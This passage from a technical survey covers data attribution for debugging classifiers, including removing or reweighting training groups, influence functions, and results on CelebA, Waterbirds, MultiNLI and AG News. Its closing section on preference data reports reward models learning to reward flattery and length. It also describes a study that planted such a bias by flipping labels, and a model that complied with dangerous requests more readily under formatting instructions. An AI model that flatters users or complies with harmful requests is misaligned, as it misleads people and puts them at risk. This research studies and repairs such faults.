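which is negative only if $x$ is below −1. Images with estimates between −1 and 0 are helpful on average, but the rule removes them. The same applies whenever most training images help, and they apparently do here, since D3M keeps three quarters or more of them.

Finally, TRAK treats the trained network as a linear model with fixed features, so its scores leave out any help an image gives in learning those features. A network trained from random weights has to learn its features from the training images, and even an image that pushes the classifier in the wrong direction may help with that.

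Searching for the best size on the validation set takes at least one more training run per size. The validation set may also be too small to distinguish between neighbouring sizes. The Waterbirds validation set has 133 images of waterbirds on land, so an accuracy of 85% on them has a standard error of about three percentage points.

### Removing whole subpopulations

A list of 10,000 images is hard to examine or explain, so Jain and colleagues described the images D3M had flagged using CelebA's annotations other than age and gender, such as hair colour and eyeglasses. They combined each annotation with the label to form subpopulations like "young, eyeglasses" and averaged the group alignment scores within each. The five with the lowest averages were young people with grey hair or blond hair, and old people with stubble, bushy eyebrows or sideburns. Most of these probably consist mainly of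 young women or old men, the two majority groups.

Removing all five and retraining gave a worst-group accuracy of 68.4%, which is 12 points higher than plain training and 7 points lower than removing images by their scores. Removing the describable groups therefore achieved a little over 60% of the improvement from score-based removal.

Part of the 7-point gap probably comes from removing whole groups, because a subpopulation with a negative average score still contains helpful images. If 600 of its 1,000 images score −0.2 and the other 400 score +0.1, removing all 1,000 has a predicted gain of 80, while removing only the 600 harmful ones has a predicted gain of 120.

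The choice of groups also matters. Ranking by average score favours small groups with very harmful members. A subpopulation of 200 images with an average of −0.5 would rank far above one of 10,000 images with an average of −0.03, even though their total scores are −100 and −300. Jain and colleagues combined the label with only one annotation at a time, so they could not separate, for example, old men with stubble and dark hair from other old men with stubble.

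The sizes of the five subpopulations aren't reported, so the gap can't be attributed to any one of these causes. The groups may have been too small. The result is good evidence that much of the harm comes from groups a person can name, but weak evidence of how much accuracy a debugger loses by working with such groups.

Naming the group has advantages that the accuracy figures don't measure. A person can check a claim such as "the old men with stubble cause the failure", look for the reason, and apply the finding to the next batch of photographs. Averaging scores over hundreds of images also reduces noise, at least if the errors in individual scores are independent.

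### Correlation or wrong labels

Jain and colleagues found labelling errors in a large share of the random images they examined from the worst subpopulations. It is therefore unclear whether the network failed because age correlates with gender in the training data or because many labels were wrong.

Only some of these errors could have misled the network. In the paper's example, an annotator had marked platinum blond hair as gray. The network never sees the hair annotation, so this mistake can't have affected its training. It only makes "young, gray hair" a misleading name for a group that includes young people with platinum blond hair. An error in the age label could mislead the network, because the network learns from that label directly.

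The two explanations also overlap, because an image can be both a label error and part of the correlation. If a young-looking man with stubble is labeled "old", his image counts toward the majority group of old men. It therefore strengthens the link between "man" and "old" in the training data, probably more than an image of a visibly old man would.

Other results on this task partly support both explanations. Reweighting reached 75.6% without identifying any wrong labels, so correcting the group proportions was enough for the full improvement, which favours the correlation explanation. The results of JTT ("just train twice") suggest label errors. JTT trains a network, collects the training images it misclassifies, and gives them more weight in a second round of training. On CelebA-Age, it raised worst-group accuracy only to 61.0% and lowered balanced accuracy from 78.0% to 68.1%. On the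 hair-colour task, it achieved the highest balanced accuracy of any method, at 92.0%. A likely reason is that annotators judge age less reliably than hair colour, so many of the misclassified faces have the wrong age label and JTT gives those errors more weight.

Attribution scores alone can't show whether label errors cause the failures. Like the ranking of slice opponents, TRAK's ranking favours hard and mislabelled images, so label errors would rank near the top even if thousands of correctly labelled images did most of the harm to worst-group accuracy. A direct test would correct the age labels in the flagged subpopulations, keep all the images and retrain. If worst-group accuracy rose as much as it does after removal, the labels would be the cause, and the debugger would not need to discard any data. Jain and colleagues did not run this test.

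### Searching for groups that a person can describe

Jain and colleagues scored single images first, then looked for descriptions. Gopher, which Pradhan, Zhu and colleagues (2021) introduced in *Interpretable Data-Based Explanations for Fairness Debugging*, searches over descriptions directly. It works on tables about people, where each column can be part of a description.

A description, or *pattern*, is a combination of conditions such as "age 45 or over and female". Let $\mathcal F$ measure the classifier's bias, for instance the difference between two groups in the share of favourable predictions. The *causal responsibility* of a pattern $\phi$ is the share of the bias that disappears after retraining without the matching examples $D(\phi)$:

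$$\mathcal R(\phi)=\frac{\mathcal F(\hat\theta_D)-\mathcal F(\hat\theta_{D\setminus D(\phi)})}{\mathcal F(\hat\theta_D)}$$

The responsibility is the leave-group-out effect with the sign reversed, divided by the original bias. Gopher divides the responsibility by the *support*, the share of the training data that matches the pattern, and calls the result the pattern's *interestingness*. If removing 5% of the data lowers the bias from 0.20 to 0.09, the responsibility is 0.55 and the interestingness is 11.

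Gopher starts its search with single-condition patterns and drops those that match too little data, typically less than 5%. It then combines pairs of patterns and keeps a combination only if its estimated responsibility is higher than that of either pattern alone. From the remaining patterns, Gopher returns the most interesting ones, skipping any that overlap too much with one already chosen. Retraining for every candidate would take too long, so Gopher estimates responsibility with influence functions.

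On a dataset of 1,000 bank customers, where a logistic regression was biased by age, the top pattern was women aged 45 or over. Retraining without these women, who made up 5% of the data, reduced the bias by 55%. The next pattern was men aged 45 or over who had repaid all their loans as agreed. Retraining without these men, who made up 6% of the data, reduced the bias by 36%. Pradhan and colleagues list the bias and the share of the data for each pattern, but not the accuracy of the retrained model. Accuracy matters because a classifier can become fairer by becoming worse. They point out that removing all the data would produce a classifier that is unbiased because it guesses.

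Pradhan and colleagues' results on the Adult dataset, census data with income as the label, show how the choice of score and errors in the estimates affect which group the search returns. The dataset gives household income for married people, and more of the married people are men, so a model learns to link men with high income. Removing all married people, about 47% of the data, would remove almost all of the bias. Pradhan and colleagues say this group isn't among the top patterns because its interestingness is low. But by their definition, its interestingness would be roughly 1/0.47, or 2.1, while the three patterns Gopher returned for a neural network had values between 0.8 and 1.8, based on measured reductions in bias. The group probably ranked low because Gopher ranks patterns by estimated effects, which they found greatly understated the true effects for neural networks.

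Deleting half of the data would be a poor repair in any case, because the problem lies in how the census recorded income. The income column should be corrected instead. Gopher can also search for the single edit that reduces the bias most when applied to all the examples in a pattern. In the bank data, changing women over 45 into men under 45 reduced the bias by 42%, compared with 55% for deleting them. On Adult, marking older divorced, separated and widowed people as married worked about as well as removing them (13.8% against 13.3%). These edits make the records false, so they are more useful for finding which columns matter than for repairing the data.

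Gopher needed about 31 minutes for the neural network on Adult, almost all of it to compute gradients and curvature before the search, which is itself fast. Retraining with one group removed took more than 10 seconds, so testing each group by retraining would be faster for fewer than about 180 groups but would take almost three hours for 1,000.

Later work extends the idea to other models and to images. *Example-based Explanations for Random Forests using Machine Unlearning* (2024) searches for similar groups when the model is a random forest, which combines many decision trees. On Adult, removing some of the subsets it found, each 5% to 15% of the data, eliminated almost all of the bias by one measure and all of it by another. In *What Data Benefits My Classifier?*, Chhabra, Li and colleagues (2024) computed an influence score for every training example and fitted a decision tree to the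 scores, so that each leaf describes a region of helpful or harmful data. They also removed up to 5% of the training set, choosing only examples with negative influence. On four datasets, including CelebA, this improved fairness far more than removing the same number at random, but on most of them it barely improved accuracy.

However, descriptions built from influence scores can be fragile. As a baseline for Gopher, Pradhan and colleagues fitted a decision tree to influence scores on the bank data. When they trained the same kind of classifier with a different software library, the tree and its explanations changed completely, and its first split moved from age to instalment rate.

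Images have no columns to search over, so the subpopulation search on CelebA was possible only because people had annotated the portraits with many attributes. For a dataset without such annotations, a debugger would first need to produce some, perhaps with an image-text model, and any errors that model made would carry over into the descriptions of the subpopulations.

### Waterbirds and CelebA-Blond

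Jain and colleagues ran the same comparison on the other two image tasks. Besides JTT, it includes DFR (deep feature reweighting), which takes a normally trained network and retrains only its last layer on a group-balanced part of the validation set. GroupDRO, from Sagawa and colleagues, minimises the loss on the attribute group where it is highest. The numbers are worst-group accuracies.

| Method | Group labels used | CelebA-Age | CelebA-Blond | Waterbirds |
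|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training | none | 56.7% | 45.9% | 57.9% |
| Auto-D3M | none | 76.0% | 83.8% | 81.0% |
| JTT | validation | 61.0% | 81.6% | 63.6% |
| DFR | validation, also for training | 70.4% | 88.4% | 89.0% |
| D3M | validation | 75.6% | 90.0% | 87.2% |
| Reweighting (RWG) | training and validation | 75.6% | 88.4% | 81.2% |
| Subsampling (SUBG) | training and validation | 68.5% | 88.3% | 85.5% |
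| GroupDRO | training and validation | 74.8% | 90.6% | 72.5% |

D3M is the only method that is first or close to first on all three tasks. Among the methods that use only validation labels, only DFR does better, and only on Waterbirds. Jain and colleagues attribute this to DFR training directly on the validation set, which has an unusually high share of waterbirds on land. The 1.8-point difference is also small given that each accuracy has a standard error of about 1.3 points, because the test set has 642 waterbirds on land.

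Discarding data does much more harm on some tasks than on others. Balancing Waterbirds by subsampling leaves only 224 of its 4,795 images, 56 per group, but this still beat reweighting by four points. The network had already learned useful features from ImageNet, so a few clean examples were enough to adapt it. Reweighting keeps all the images but shows each waterbird on land about 62 times as often as each landbird on land, so the network can easily memorise the 56 photographs of waterbirds on land. *FairDropout* (2025) describes this kind of overfitting, a large gap between training and test accuracy on the rare groups. On the hair-colour task, balancing the standard training set leaves about 5,500 of its 162,770 images, and subsampling and reweighting did equally well. The smaller dataset clearly hurt only on the age task.

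As *BiasFlow* (2026) points out, reweighting can change every layer, while retraining only the last layer, as DFR does, leaves the earlier ones unchanged. After DFR, the network can still represent the background as strongly as before, and only the final layer has stopped relying on it. *BiasFlow* adds that high worst-group accuracy doesn't prove that a network has stopped encoding the side attribute. Likewise, a rise in worst-group accuracy after D3M doesn't prove that the shortcut is gone.

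### Repairs that do not trace the cause

Some recent methods improve accuracy on the worst group without working out which training images harmed it. In *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence*, Kumar (2026) observes that a network handles most training images with a shared rule, such as "water means waterbird", and has to memorise the ones that break it. Memorised predictions should be fragile, so Kumar blurs every training image and checks whether the fully trained network changes its prediction. This requires two passes through the network per image and no group labels.

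On Waterbirds, the blur flipped about 70% of the training images in each of the two rare groups, compared with 7.3% of landbirds on land and 3.5% of waterbirds on water. It flagged 462 images, only 169 of them from a rare group. Kumar then split each class into flagged and unflagged images, gave the four groups equal weight and retrained. Worst-group accuracy rose from 57.3% to 80.8%. With the true group labels, the same procedure reached 85.8%.

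The false alarms did little harm because most of them were ordinary, correctly labelled birds that received extra weight. About 76 waterbirds were flagged, roughly half of them on land, and each counted about 14 times as much as an unflagged waterbird. Weighting by the true groups would make a waterbird on land count 19 times as much as one on water. On a task with unreliable labels, the flagged images would probably include many mislabelled ones, and giving them more weight could make the model worse, as seems to have happened with JTT on CelebA-Age.

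The right perturbation also depends on the shortcut. A blur destroys the details of the bird but leaves the colour of the background, so it suits a shortcut based on the background. If the shortcut were a small detail, such as a hospital's tag in the corner of an X-ray, the blur might flip the predictions on the common images instead. Kumar tested one dataset with one random seed and one blur size, and presents the work as a first observation.

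*SAGE*, by Luo, Zhao and Liu (2026), adds images instead of removing them. It clusters the CLIP embeddings of each class and fine-tunes an image generator to produce pictures from each cluster. It then generates as many new images as the training set contains, favouring the small clusters, and trains on both sets. Finally, it generates another set that covers all the clusters evenly and uses it to retrain the last layer, as in DFR. Without group labels, it reached 89.5% on Waterbirds and 85.7% on CelebA hair colour.

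Luo and colleagues tested the extra training images and the last-layer retraining separately, and most of the improvement came from the retraining. On Waterbirds, the extra images raised worst-group accuracy from 73.2% to 77.5%, while retraining only the last layer on generated images raised it to between 84.1% and 88.6%, depending on how many they generated. On CelebA, the extra images added five points and the retraining added at least 35. Targeting the clusters still mattered, since generated images that ignored them slightly lowered accuracy on both datasets.

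If a group is missing from the training set, adding data is the only real remedy, because there are no examples to reweight and balancing would require deleting everything. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Superclass-Guided Representation Disentanglement for Spurious Correlation Mitigation*, propose adding information instead. They specify that the task is about birds, and use CLIP's map of where the bird is in each picture to separate features of the bird from features of the background. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) presents a removal method intended to select a subset of a given size in which all groups are equally represented, without using group labels.

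These methods can repair a classifier without explaining its failure. Kumar's procedure finds images that counteract the shortcut, and SAGE finds rare clusters. Neither can identify the photographer, website or annotation rule that produced the harmful images, which someone would need to know to keep the same problem out of the next dataset.

### Baselines that change from paper to paper

Comparing these results across papers is risky. Luo and colleagues copied their figures for the competing methods on Waterbirds and CelebA from the original papers, while Jain and colleagues ran the methods themselves. The two sets of worst-group accuracies differ greatly on one dataset and hardly at all on the other:

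| Method | Waterbirds, Jain and colleagues | Waterbirds, Luo and colleagues | CelebA hair colour, Jain and colleagues | CelebA hair colour, Luo and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 57.9% | 73.2% | 45.9% | 44.6% |
| JTT | 63.6% | 86.7% | 81.6% | 81.1% |
| DFR | 89.0% | 92.9% | 88.4% | 88.3% |
| GroupDRO | 72.5% | 89.9% | 90.6% | 88.9% |

D3M beats JTT on Waterbirds by 24 points in the first column, but the two are practically tied in the second. Luo and colleagues use the larger ResNet-50, but network size doesn't explain the difference in plain training, because Kumar also used a ResNet-50 with ImageNet weights and got 57.3%. Training settings are the more likely cause. *Better than Balancing*, an earlier paper on removing training examples by attribution, notes that methods that change the training procedure can be especially sensitive to regularisation and the choice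 of settings. The 17-point difference for GroupDRO on Waterbirds fits this.

Measuring each method against its own baseline doesn't solve the problem. On Waterbirds, D3M gained 29 points, Kumar's method 24 and SAGE 16, but SAGE ended with the highest accuracy and Kumar's method with the lowest. The result with true group labels isn't a fixed upper limit either, since D3M reached 87.2% with a smaller network, more than the 85.8% from Kumar's reweighting by the true groups. The claims about D3M are therefore safer on CelebA-Blond, where the baselines agree to within two points, than on Waterbirds.

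## Tracing and removing training groups in text classifiers

In text, the spurious cue is often a single word. MultiNLI is a dataset of English sentence pairs, labeled by whether the second sentence follows from the first (entailment), contradicts it or does neither (neutral). Crowdworkers wrote the second sentences. Given "Met my first girlfriend that way", one wrote "I didn't meet my first girlfriend until later" as a contradiction. Negation is an easy way to contradict a sentence, so negation words are more common in contradictions than in the other two classes. A classifier that learns to predict "contradiction" from the word "not" will fail on entailment pairs where the second sentence contains "not". The three labels, each with or without a negation word, make six attribute groups.

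Text also differs from images in where the training groups come from. Many text datasets record which annotator, labelling rule or source produced each example, so a debugger gets describable groups without annotating anything. Text classifiers are usually language models pretrained on a large amount of other text, and deleting task examples doesn't undo the effects of that pretraining. If the model already associates "not" with disagreement, removing examples can only keep the later training from strengthening the association.

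### Labelling rules and crowdworkers

Koh and colleagues studied two datasets with ready-made groups. The first contains sentences that mention a chemical and a disease, and the task is to predict whether the chemical causes the disease. The 24,177 training examples were labelled by 28 rules rather than by hand. Earlier researchers had derived these rules from people's written explanations. Each rule labelled the sentences it applied to and gave no label to the rest. If several rules labelled a sentence, Koh and colleagues included one copy per rule and divided the weight equally among the copies. Each rule's training group consists of all the copies it labelled.

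They trained a logistic regression, estimated each rule's influence on the test loss, and then retrained without each rule in turn. The estimates ranked the rules in almost the same order as retraining did, with a rank correlation that rounded to 1. A rule's influence grew with its *coverage*, the share of sentences it labelled, but showed no relation to its *precision*, the share of its labels that were correct.

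Class balance partly explains this result, so it doesn't necessarily mean that accurate labels don't matter. Each rule can assign only one label, either "causes" or "does not cause". Removing a rule with high coverage therefore changes the class balance, which makes the classifier better on one class and worse on the other. Rules that assign "causes" improved results on test sentences that describe a causal link and worsened them on the others. If the error slice consists of causal sentences that the classifier misses, the "does not cause" rules with the highest coverage would look like the most harmful training groups, even if nearly all their labels were correct.

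The second case study groups MultiNLI's 392,702 training pairs by which of 380 crowdworkers wrote them. The predicted and actual effects of removing one worker's examples had rank correlations of 0.77 to 0.86, depending on the test data. Unlike in the first case study, the number of examples in a group did not predict its influence.

Koh and colleagues give conflicting accounts of how the most prolific worker, who wrote 35,000 pairs (9% of the training set), affected performance. In the main text, they report that retraining without these pairs lowered test performance, so the pairs helped. In the appendix, they write that the worker lowered performance on many genres of text. They define influence as the effect of removal, which makes its sign easy to misread, but this doesn't show which account is right.

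The effects also depended on the genre. Workers who improved performance on fiction, face-to-face conversations and texts about the 9/11 attacks tended to lower it on travel guides, government documents and letters, and vice versa. A worker who greatly improves performance on one kind of text but lowers it on another can therefore have little effect on overall accuracy.

Both studies used logistic regression, which reached only 50.4% accuracy on MultiNLI, where guessing would give about 33%. On MultiNLI, its input was the average word vectors of the two sentences, concatenated. This model adds up evidence from each sentence separately and cannot compare them, so much of what it learned was probably word cues like negation. The worker effects may then reflect which words people used more than how well they wrote entailments and contradictions. Koh and colleagues suggest repeating the study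 with better models.

### Removing training pairs from MultiNLI

Jain and colleagues applied D3M to MultiNLI with the same comparison methods as on the image tasks. The table also gives balanced accuracy.

| Method | Group labels used | Worst-group accuracy | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training | none | 67.2% | 80.9% |
| Auto-D3M | none | 75.0% | not reported |
| JTT | validation | 72.6% | 78.6% |
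| DFR | validation, also for training | 74.7% | 82.1% |
| D3M | validation | 76.0% | 81.5% |
| Reweighting | training and validation | 68.4% | 78.6% |
| Subsampling | training and validation | 67.8% | 73.6% |
| GroupDRO | training and validation | 77.7% | 81.4% |

D3M gained almost nine points on the worst group without lowering balanced accuracy. (Jain and colleagues give 75.5% instead of 76.0% in their appendix.) Only GroupDRO did better, and it needs group labels for the whole training set. A person picked Auto-D3M's principal component for its link to negation, so the method's 75.0% doesn't show that it would have found negation on its own.

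Balancing worked well on Waterbirds and CelebA-Blond but gained almost nothing here. Subsampling raised worst-group accuracy by 0.6 points and lowered balanced accuracy by more than seven. The likely cause of that drop is the amount of discarded data. A balanced subset can be at most six times as large as the rarest attribute group, and learning to compare two sentences probably takes more examples than that. Losing the negation cue can't explain the drop, because balanced accuracy counts all six groups equally, and in such a mixture a negation word on its own carries no information about the label.

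The result for DFR supports this explanation. DFR, which uses balanced data only for the last layer, reached the highest balanced accuracy of any method and gained 7.5 points on the worst group. The network therefore learned useful features from the full dataset that it did not learn from the subsampled data.

But discarding data isn't the full explanation, since reweighting keeps every pair and gained only 1.2 points. The model may have memorised the rare pairs because they were repeated many times, as seems to have happened with the rare Waterbirds images. The groups may also differ in difficulty, and equal weights correct only for size. GroupDRO and D3M, the two methods that did best, give more weight to groups with high loss.

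### The case against balancing text

Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022), in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, argue more broadly that balancing can't remove all spurious correlations from a text dataset and shouldn't try to. They first argue that balancing single words is not enough. For example, a sentiment dataset might have four training phrases, with "very good" and "not bad" labelled positive and "very bad" and "not good" labelled negative. The words are balanced because each appears once with each label, but a model can still memorise the four word pairs. It would then label "not very good" positive because it contains "very good".

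One could also balance pairs of words, and then longer combinations. Schwartz and Stanovsky also argue that this eventually removes everything there is to learn. Their example is a function of two binary inputs that equals 1 when the inputs differ. Neither input is informative alone, but together they determine the answer. Balancing the pairs makes every combination appear equally often with both answers, so the function can no longer be learned from the data. In a dataset whose longest text has $n$ words, balancing all combinations of up to $n$ words leaves no signal. They leave open whether some intermediate amount of balancing removes the spurious correlations and keeps the useful ones.

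Third, they argue that some of these correlations are knowledge. People are usually happy to receive a gift, so a reader who learns only that someone received one should assume that the person is happy. Even for single words, it is hard to tell a cue from knowledge. In SNLI, an older dataset similar to MultiNLI, the word "cat" correlates with contradiction because of how annotators wrote their sentences. The word "not" also correlates with contradiction, but arguably for a good reason.

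The first two points apply to removing every correlation. Someone debugging a model usually has one specific cue in mind, and balancing negation against the label in MultiNLI leaves nearly all word combinations intact. Schwartz and Stanovsky concede in a footnote that balancing mitigates some spurious correlations and can improve generalisation. For a single cue, the practical problem is the loss of data.

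MultiNLI has other shortcuts besides negation, but the worst-group accuracy that Jain and colleagues report covers only groups defined by negation. A repaired classifier could reach 76% on this measure and still rely on another shortcut as much as before.

### Looking for a suspected cue among influential examples

One such cue is *lexical overlap*. If every word of the second sentence appears in the first, a classifier may answer "entailment" regardless of word order. HANS, a diagnostic dataset, consists entirely of such pairs, only half of which are true entailments. In *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions*, Han, Wallace and Tsvetkov tried to detect the cue from the training examples that influence a prediction.

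They first checked whether influence functions work for BERT at all. They trained it on 10,000 film-review sentences labelled by sentiment and, separately, on 10,000 MultiNLI pairs with the neutral and contradiction classes merged. For each test example, they removed 10% of the training data in four different ways, retrained with five random seeds, and measured the change in the model's confidence in its original prediction:

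| Removed 10% | Sentiment | Sentence pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Strongest support for the prediction | −6.0 points | −11.6 points |
| Strongest opposition | +0.2 | +2.0 |
| Scores closest to zero | −1.3 | +1.0 |
| Random | −1.7 | +0.1 |

Removing the supporting examples had by far the largest effect. The opposing examples were harder to identify, since removing them changed confidence by only about two points more than removing random ones. This difference suits debugging, because after a wrong prediction one would remove the examples that support it. The method was slow, taking about ten minutes on one graphics processor to compute scores for one test input, even with this small training set.

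To test whether a model uses lexical overlap, Han, Wallace and Tsvetkov plotted each training pair's overlap against its influence on a test prediction and fitted a quadratic curve. If the model uses overlap, the training pairs that most strongly support or oppose the prediction should have high overlap, so the curve should be U-shaped, with a larger quadratic coefficient for a stronger U. The average coefficient was 0.0033 for HANS examples, but only 0.00065 for 50 ordinary MultiNLI pairs. On HANS, it was almost the same whether or not the model predicted entailment, so the model seems to pick up on overlap even when it doesn't answer "entailment".

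They then put two cues, overlap and negation, in conflict by taking true entailments from HANS and adding "not" to the second sentence. The coefficient for overlap fell from 0.0031 to 0.0005, and the one for negation rose from −0.0011 to 0.0003. This shows that changing a single word of the input can change the training group behind a prediction, which is useful to know when choosing what to remove.

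The evidence is limited to a few dozen test pairs, and Han, Wallace and Tsvetkov call a U-shape a necessary but not sufficient condition for showing that the model uses the cue. High-overlap pairs may be influential because they resemble the test pair in some other way. Removing a tenth of the highest-scoring examples showed that the scores carry information, but it didn't test the cue. That would require, for example, removing the high-overlap entailment pairs and measuring accuracy on HANS.

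### Two slices of news stories

Wang and colleagues applied InfEmbed to AG News without a particular cue in mind. Their BERT classifier sorted news stories into four classes, including "world", "business" and "science/technology", and made 475 errors on the 7,600 test stories. They divided the test set into 25 clusters and examined the nine that had at least 10 stories and at most 10% accuracy. These nine clusters contained 452 stories, with an overall accuracy of 3%.

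These nine slices therefore contain more than 90% of all the classifier's errors. InfEmbed separated the errors from the correct predictions very well, but that also makes any description of the slices vulnerable to the selection effect that Johnson and colleagues describe.

One slice consists of 45 business stories that the classifier labelled "world". They include stories about the sales of the British supermarket chain Tesco, a claim by the Nigerian Senate against Shell and a strike threat by cocoa farmers in the Ivory Coast. Wang and colleagues suggest that the classifier may label any text that names a country "world". This is plausible, but checking it requires measuring the classifier's accuracy on all business stories that name a country. If it holds, the training group to examine would be the "world" stories that name countries, though deleting many of them might leave too little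 data for the classifier to learn to recognise world news.

In another slice, 94% of the 139 stories have the label "science/technology", and the classifier called 93% of them "business". They include a report on Intel's quarterly profits and one on Google's new desktop search. Wang and colleagues think these stories may be mislabelled. If so, the classifier was right about most of them, and the fix is to correct the test labels. Correcting all roughly 135 errors in this slice would raise accuracy by almost two points without any retraining. The two classes may also simply overlap, since a story about Intel's profits fits both. The training labels would then be equally inconsistent, and removing one side of the overlap would only move the boundary between them.

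### Training against a cue instead of deleting it

Han and Tsvetkov (2021), in *Influence Tuning*, use attribution scores to change the model rather than the dataset. They want a training example's influence to depend on the feature that defines the class, not on a cue that only correlates with it. In their example, a classifier separates short sentences from long ones, and each sentence starts with an extra word, "Negative." or "Positive.", that matches the class 90% of the time. Two long training sentences should have about the same influence on a long test sentence, whatever their first word.

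They measure influence as the cosine similarity between the loss gradients of two examples. For a randomly chosen example $z$, they draw $k$ training examples $z_{A_i}$ with the same label and the same cue, and $k$ examples $z_{B_i}$ with the same label and a different cue. The additional loss is

$$\mathcal J=\Big(\frac1k\sum_{i=1}^k\mathcal I(z_{A_i},z)-\frac1k\sum_{i=1}^k\mathcal I(z_{B_i},z)\Big)^2$$

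where $\mathcal I$ is the influence. If the two averages are 0.30 and 0.15, the loss is 0.0225, and it is zero when they agree. Training alternates between steps on the ordinary loss and steps on $\mathcal J$.

Embedding tuning, a variant that needs less computation, uses only the last-layer weights for the true class. Because the examples share that class, the prediction errors cancel out of the cosine similarity, and the influence is just the similarity of the two examples' internal representations.

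Han and Tsvetkov tested both versions with BERT on the sentence-length task and on a grammar task, in which the classifier has to detect whether the main verb ends in "-ing". The order of "the" and "a" gives the same answer in all but about 15 of the 5,000 training sentences for the grammar task. They compared both versions with adversarial training, which penalises the model for representing the cue. The table shows accuracy on test sets where the cue is much less reliable.

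| Method | Sentence length | Grammar |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 76.0% | 75.3% |
| Adversarial training | 78.4% | 83.4% |
| Influence tuning | 80.5% | 88.2% |
| Embedding tuning | 82.2% | 87.5% |
| Training without the cue | 85.0% | not tested |

Influence tuning closed about half of the gap to a model trained on sentences without the extra word. It discards no data, but the cue must be known and labelled on at least some training examples. With only 5% of examples labelled, the method still beat ordinary fine-tuning on both tasks, by 2 and 6 points. Those averages exclude runs that failed to learn even the training set (up to two in five), so they make the results look somewhat better than they are. Both datasets are artificial, and the cue is either an inserted word or a fixed word order. A partly informative cue, such as negation, would be harder to handle, because forcing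 its influence to zero could remove useful knowledge.

### Preference data for language models

Chatbot developers face the same problem with *preference data*, which consists of pairs of responses to a prompt, each pair labeled with the response an annotator preferred. A reward model learns from these pairs to score new responses, and a developer can then train the chatbot to write responses that score highly. Annotators tend to prefer longer responses and ones that agree with the user, so the reward model can learn to use length or agreement as a proxy for quality.

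*Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions* (2025) tests whether influence scores can find the preference pairs that bias a reward model. The researchers flipped some preference labels to create a bias towards length or flattery, fine-tuned the language model Llama-3-8B as a reward model, and flagged the pairs whose scores exceeded a threshold. Influence functions detected the biased pairs better than every baseline. They depended on a carefully designed validation set of unbiased pairs, which serves as the error slice. The researchers knew which cue to design this set for because they had planted the bias.

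Balancing lowers accuracy here too. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites work by Bu and colleagues (2025) on two ways to reduce the link between length and reward: balancing the data by length, and giving length its own output in the model. Both weakened the link, but they lowered overall accuracy in predicting preferences and more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where annotators favoured the longer response. The second method discards no data, so the loss of accuracy can't come only from a smaller training set, as it could on MultiNLI. Length is sometimes a real sign of quality. *Reward Bias Substitution* mainly argues that suppressing one cue in training pushes the model towards others, which is close to Schwartz and Stanovsky's first point.

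Only one of these recent studies traces a failure that nobody planted and then retrains the model. *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (Xiao and Aranguri, 2026) examined OLMo 2, an open language model, after its developers had trained it directly on preference pairs. The model complied with dangerous requests more readily when the prompt also contained harmless formatting instructions. Xiao and Aranguri represented this behaviour and each preference pair as differences between the model's internal activations, then ranked the pairs by cosine similarity to the behaviour.

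Retraining without the top-ranked pairs reduced the harmful behaviour by 63%, and retraining with their labels switched reduced it by 78%. The first figure is the better estimate of how much of the behaviour these pairs caused, because switching labels also trains the model against it. The remaining 37% may come from pairs the ranking missed or from earlier stages of training, which the removal didn't affect. Switching the labels is the better option for someone who only wants to repair the model, provided the new labels are correct.

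Xiao and Aranguri report that their ranking beat gradient-based attribution and, once trained, used less than a tenth of the compute. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025) also bases attribution on the model's internal representations instead of its parameters, on the grounds that existing methods struggle with the number of parameters in large language models. Different methods can select different data, and *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that someone could choose whichever method supports the claim they want to make. The direct way to compare methods is to retrain without the pairs each one selects.

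## Predicting the effect of removing a whole group

A debugger can predict the effect of removing a candidate group before retraining without it. The standard prediction is *group influence*, the sum of the influence scores of the group's members. Adding existing scores takes almost no time, so a debugger can compare thousands of candidate groups. But influence scores estimate the effect of a small change to the training data, and a group can be a large part of that data. For example, D3M removed about a fifth of the CelebA-Age portraits.

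### Extrapolating from a small change

Imagine lowering the weight of the group $S$ gradually instead of deleting it at once:

$$\hat\theta(t)=\arg\min_\theta\;\frac1n\Big[\sum_{i\notin S}\ell(z_i;\theta)+(1-t)\sum_{i\in S}\ell(z_i;\theta)\Big]$$

At $t=0$ this is ordinary training on all the data, and at $t=1$ the group is gone. The leave-group-out effect is $F(\hat\theta(1))-F(\hat\theta(0))$, where $F$ is the quantity of interest, such as the loss on the error slice. Koh and colleagues describe group influence as the slope of this path at $t=0$, extended in a straight line to $t=1$. Differentiating as for a single example gives

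$$\hat{\mathcal I}(S)=\frac1n\,\nabla F(\hat\theta)^\top H^{-1}\sum_{i\in S}\nabla\ell(z_i;\hat\theta)$$

The formula depends on the group only through the sum of its members' gradients, and it multiplies every gradient by the same inverse Hessian. Each example therefore contributes the same amount to the estimate whether it is removed alone or with a thousand others. The estimate is additive because it uses the gradients and Hessian from before any examples were removed.

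A very small model shows the error this causes. Suppose we estimate a mean $\theta$ from 80 points at 0 and 20 points at 1, using half the squared distance as the loss. The estimate is 0.20 with all the points and 0 without the 20 points at 1, so the true effect of removing them is −0.20.

Each point at 1 has the gradient $0.2-1=-0.8$, and the 20 gradients sum to −16. The average loss has a curvature of 1, so group influence predicts

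$$\frac{1}{100}\times1\times(-16)=-0.16$$

The path is $\hat\theta(t)=20(1-t)/(100-20t)$. Its slope changes from −0.16 at the start to −0.25 at the end, whereas the straight line's slope is constant. The path steepens because the total weight shrinks as the group is removed, so each further reduction in the group's weight moves the estimate more.

If all examples have the same curvature, as they do here, group influence captures a fraction $1-\alpha$ of the true change in $\theta$, where $\alpha$ is the share of the data removed. It misses 1% of the change when the group is 1% of the data and 50% when the group is half of the data. The estimates for groups of equal size are all too small by the same factor, so their order is still correct.

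### Recomputing the curvature

A *Newton step* repairs this error by using the curvature of the data that remain:

$$\hat\theta_{D\setminus S}-\hat\theta\approx\frac1n\Big(H-\frac1n\sum_{i\in S}\nabla^2\ell(z_i;\hat\theta)\Big)^{-1}\sum_{i\in S}\nabla\ell(z_i;\hat\theta)$$

In the example, the 20 points supply 0.2 of the total curvature of 1, leaving 0.8. The prediction becomes $-0.16/0.8=-0.20$, which is exact. Koh and colleagues prove that the step is always exact for quadratic losses. For other losses, they bound its error by a quantity that shrinks as regularisation, the penalty on large parameters, gets stronger.

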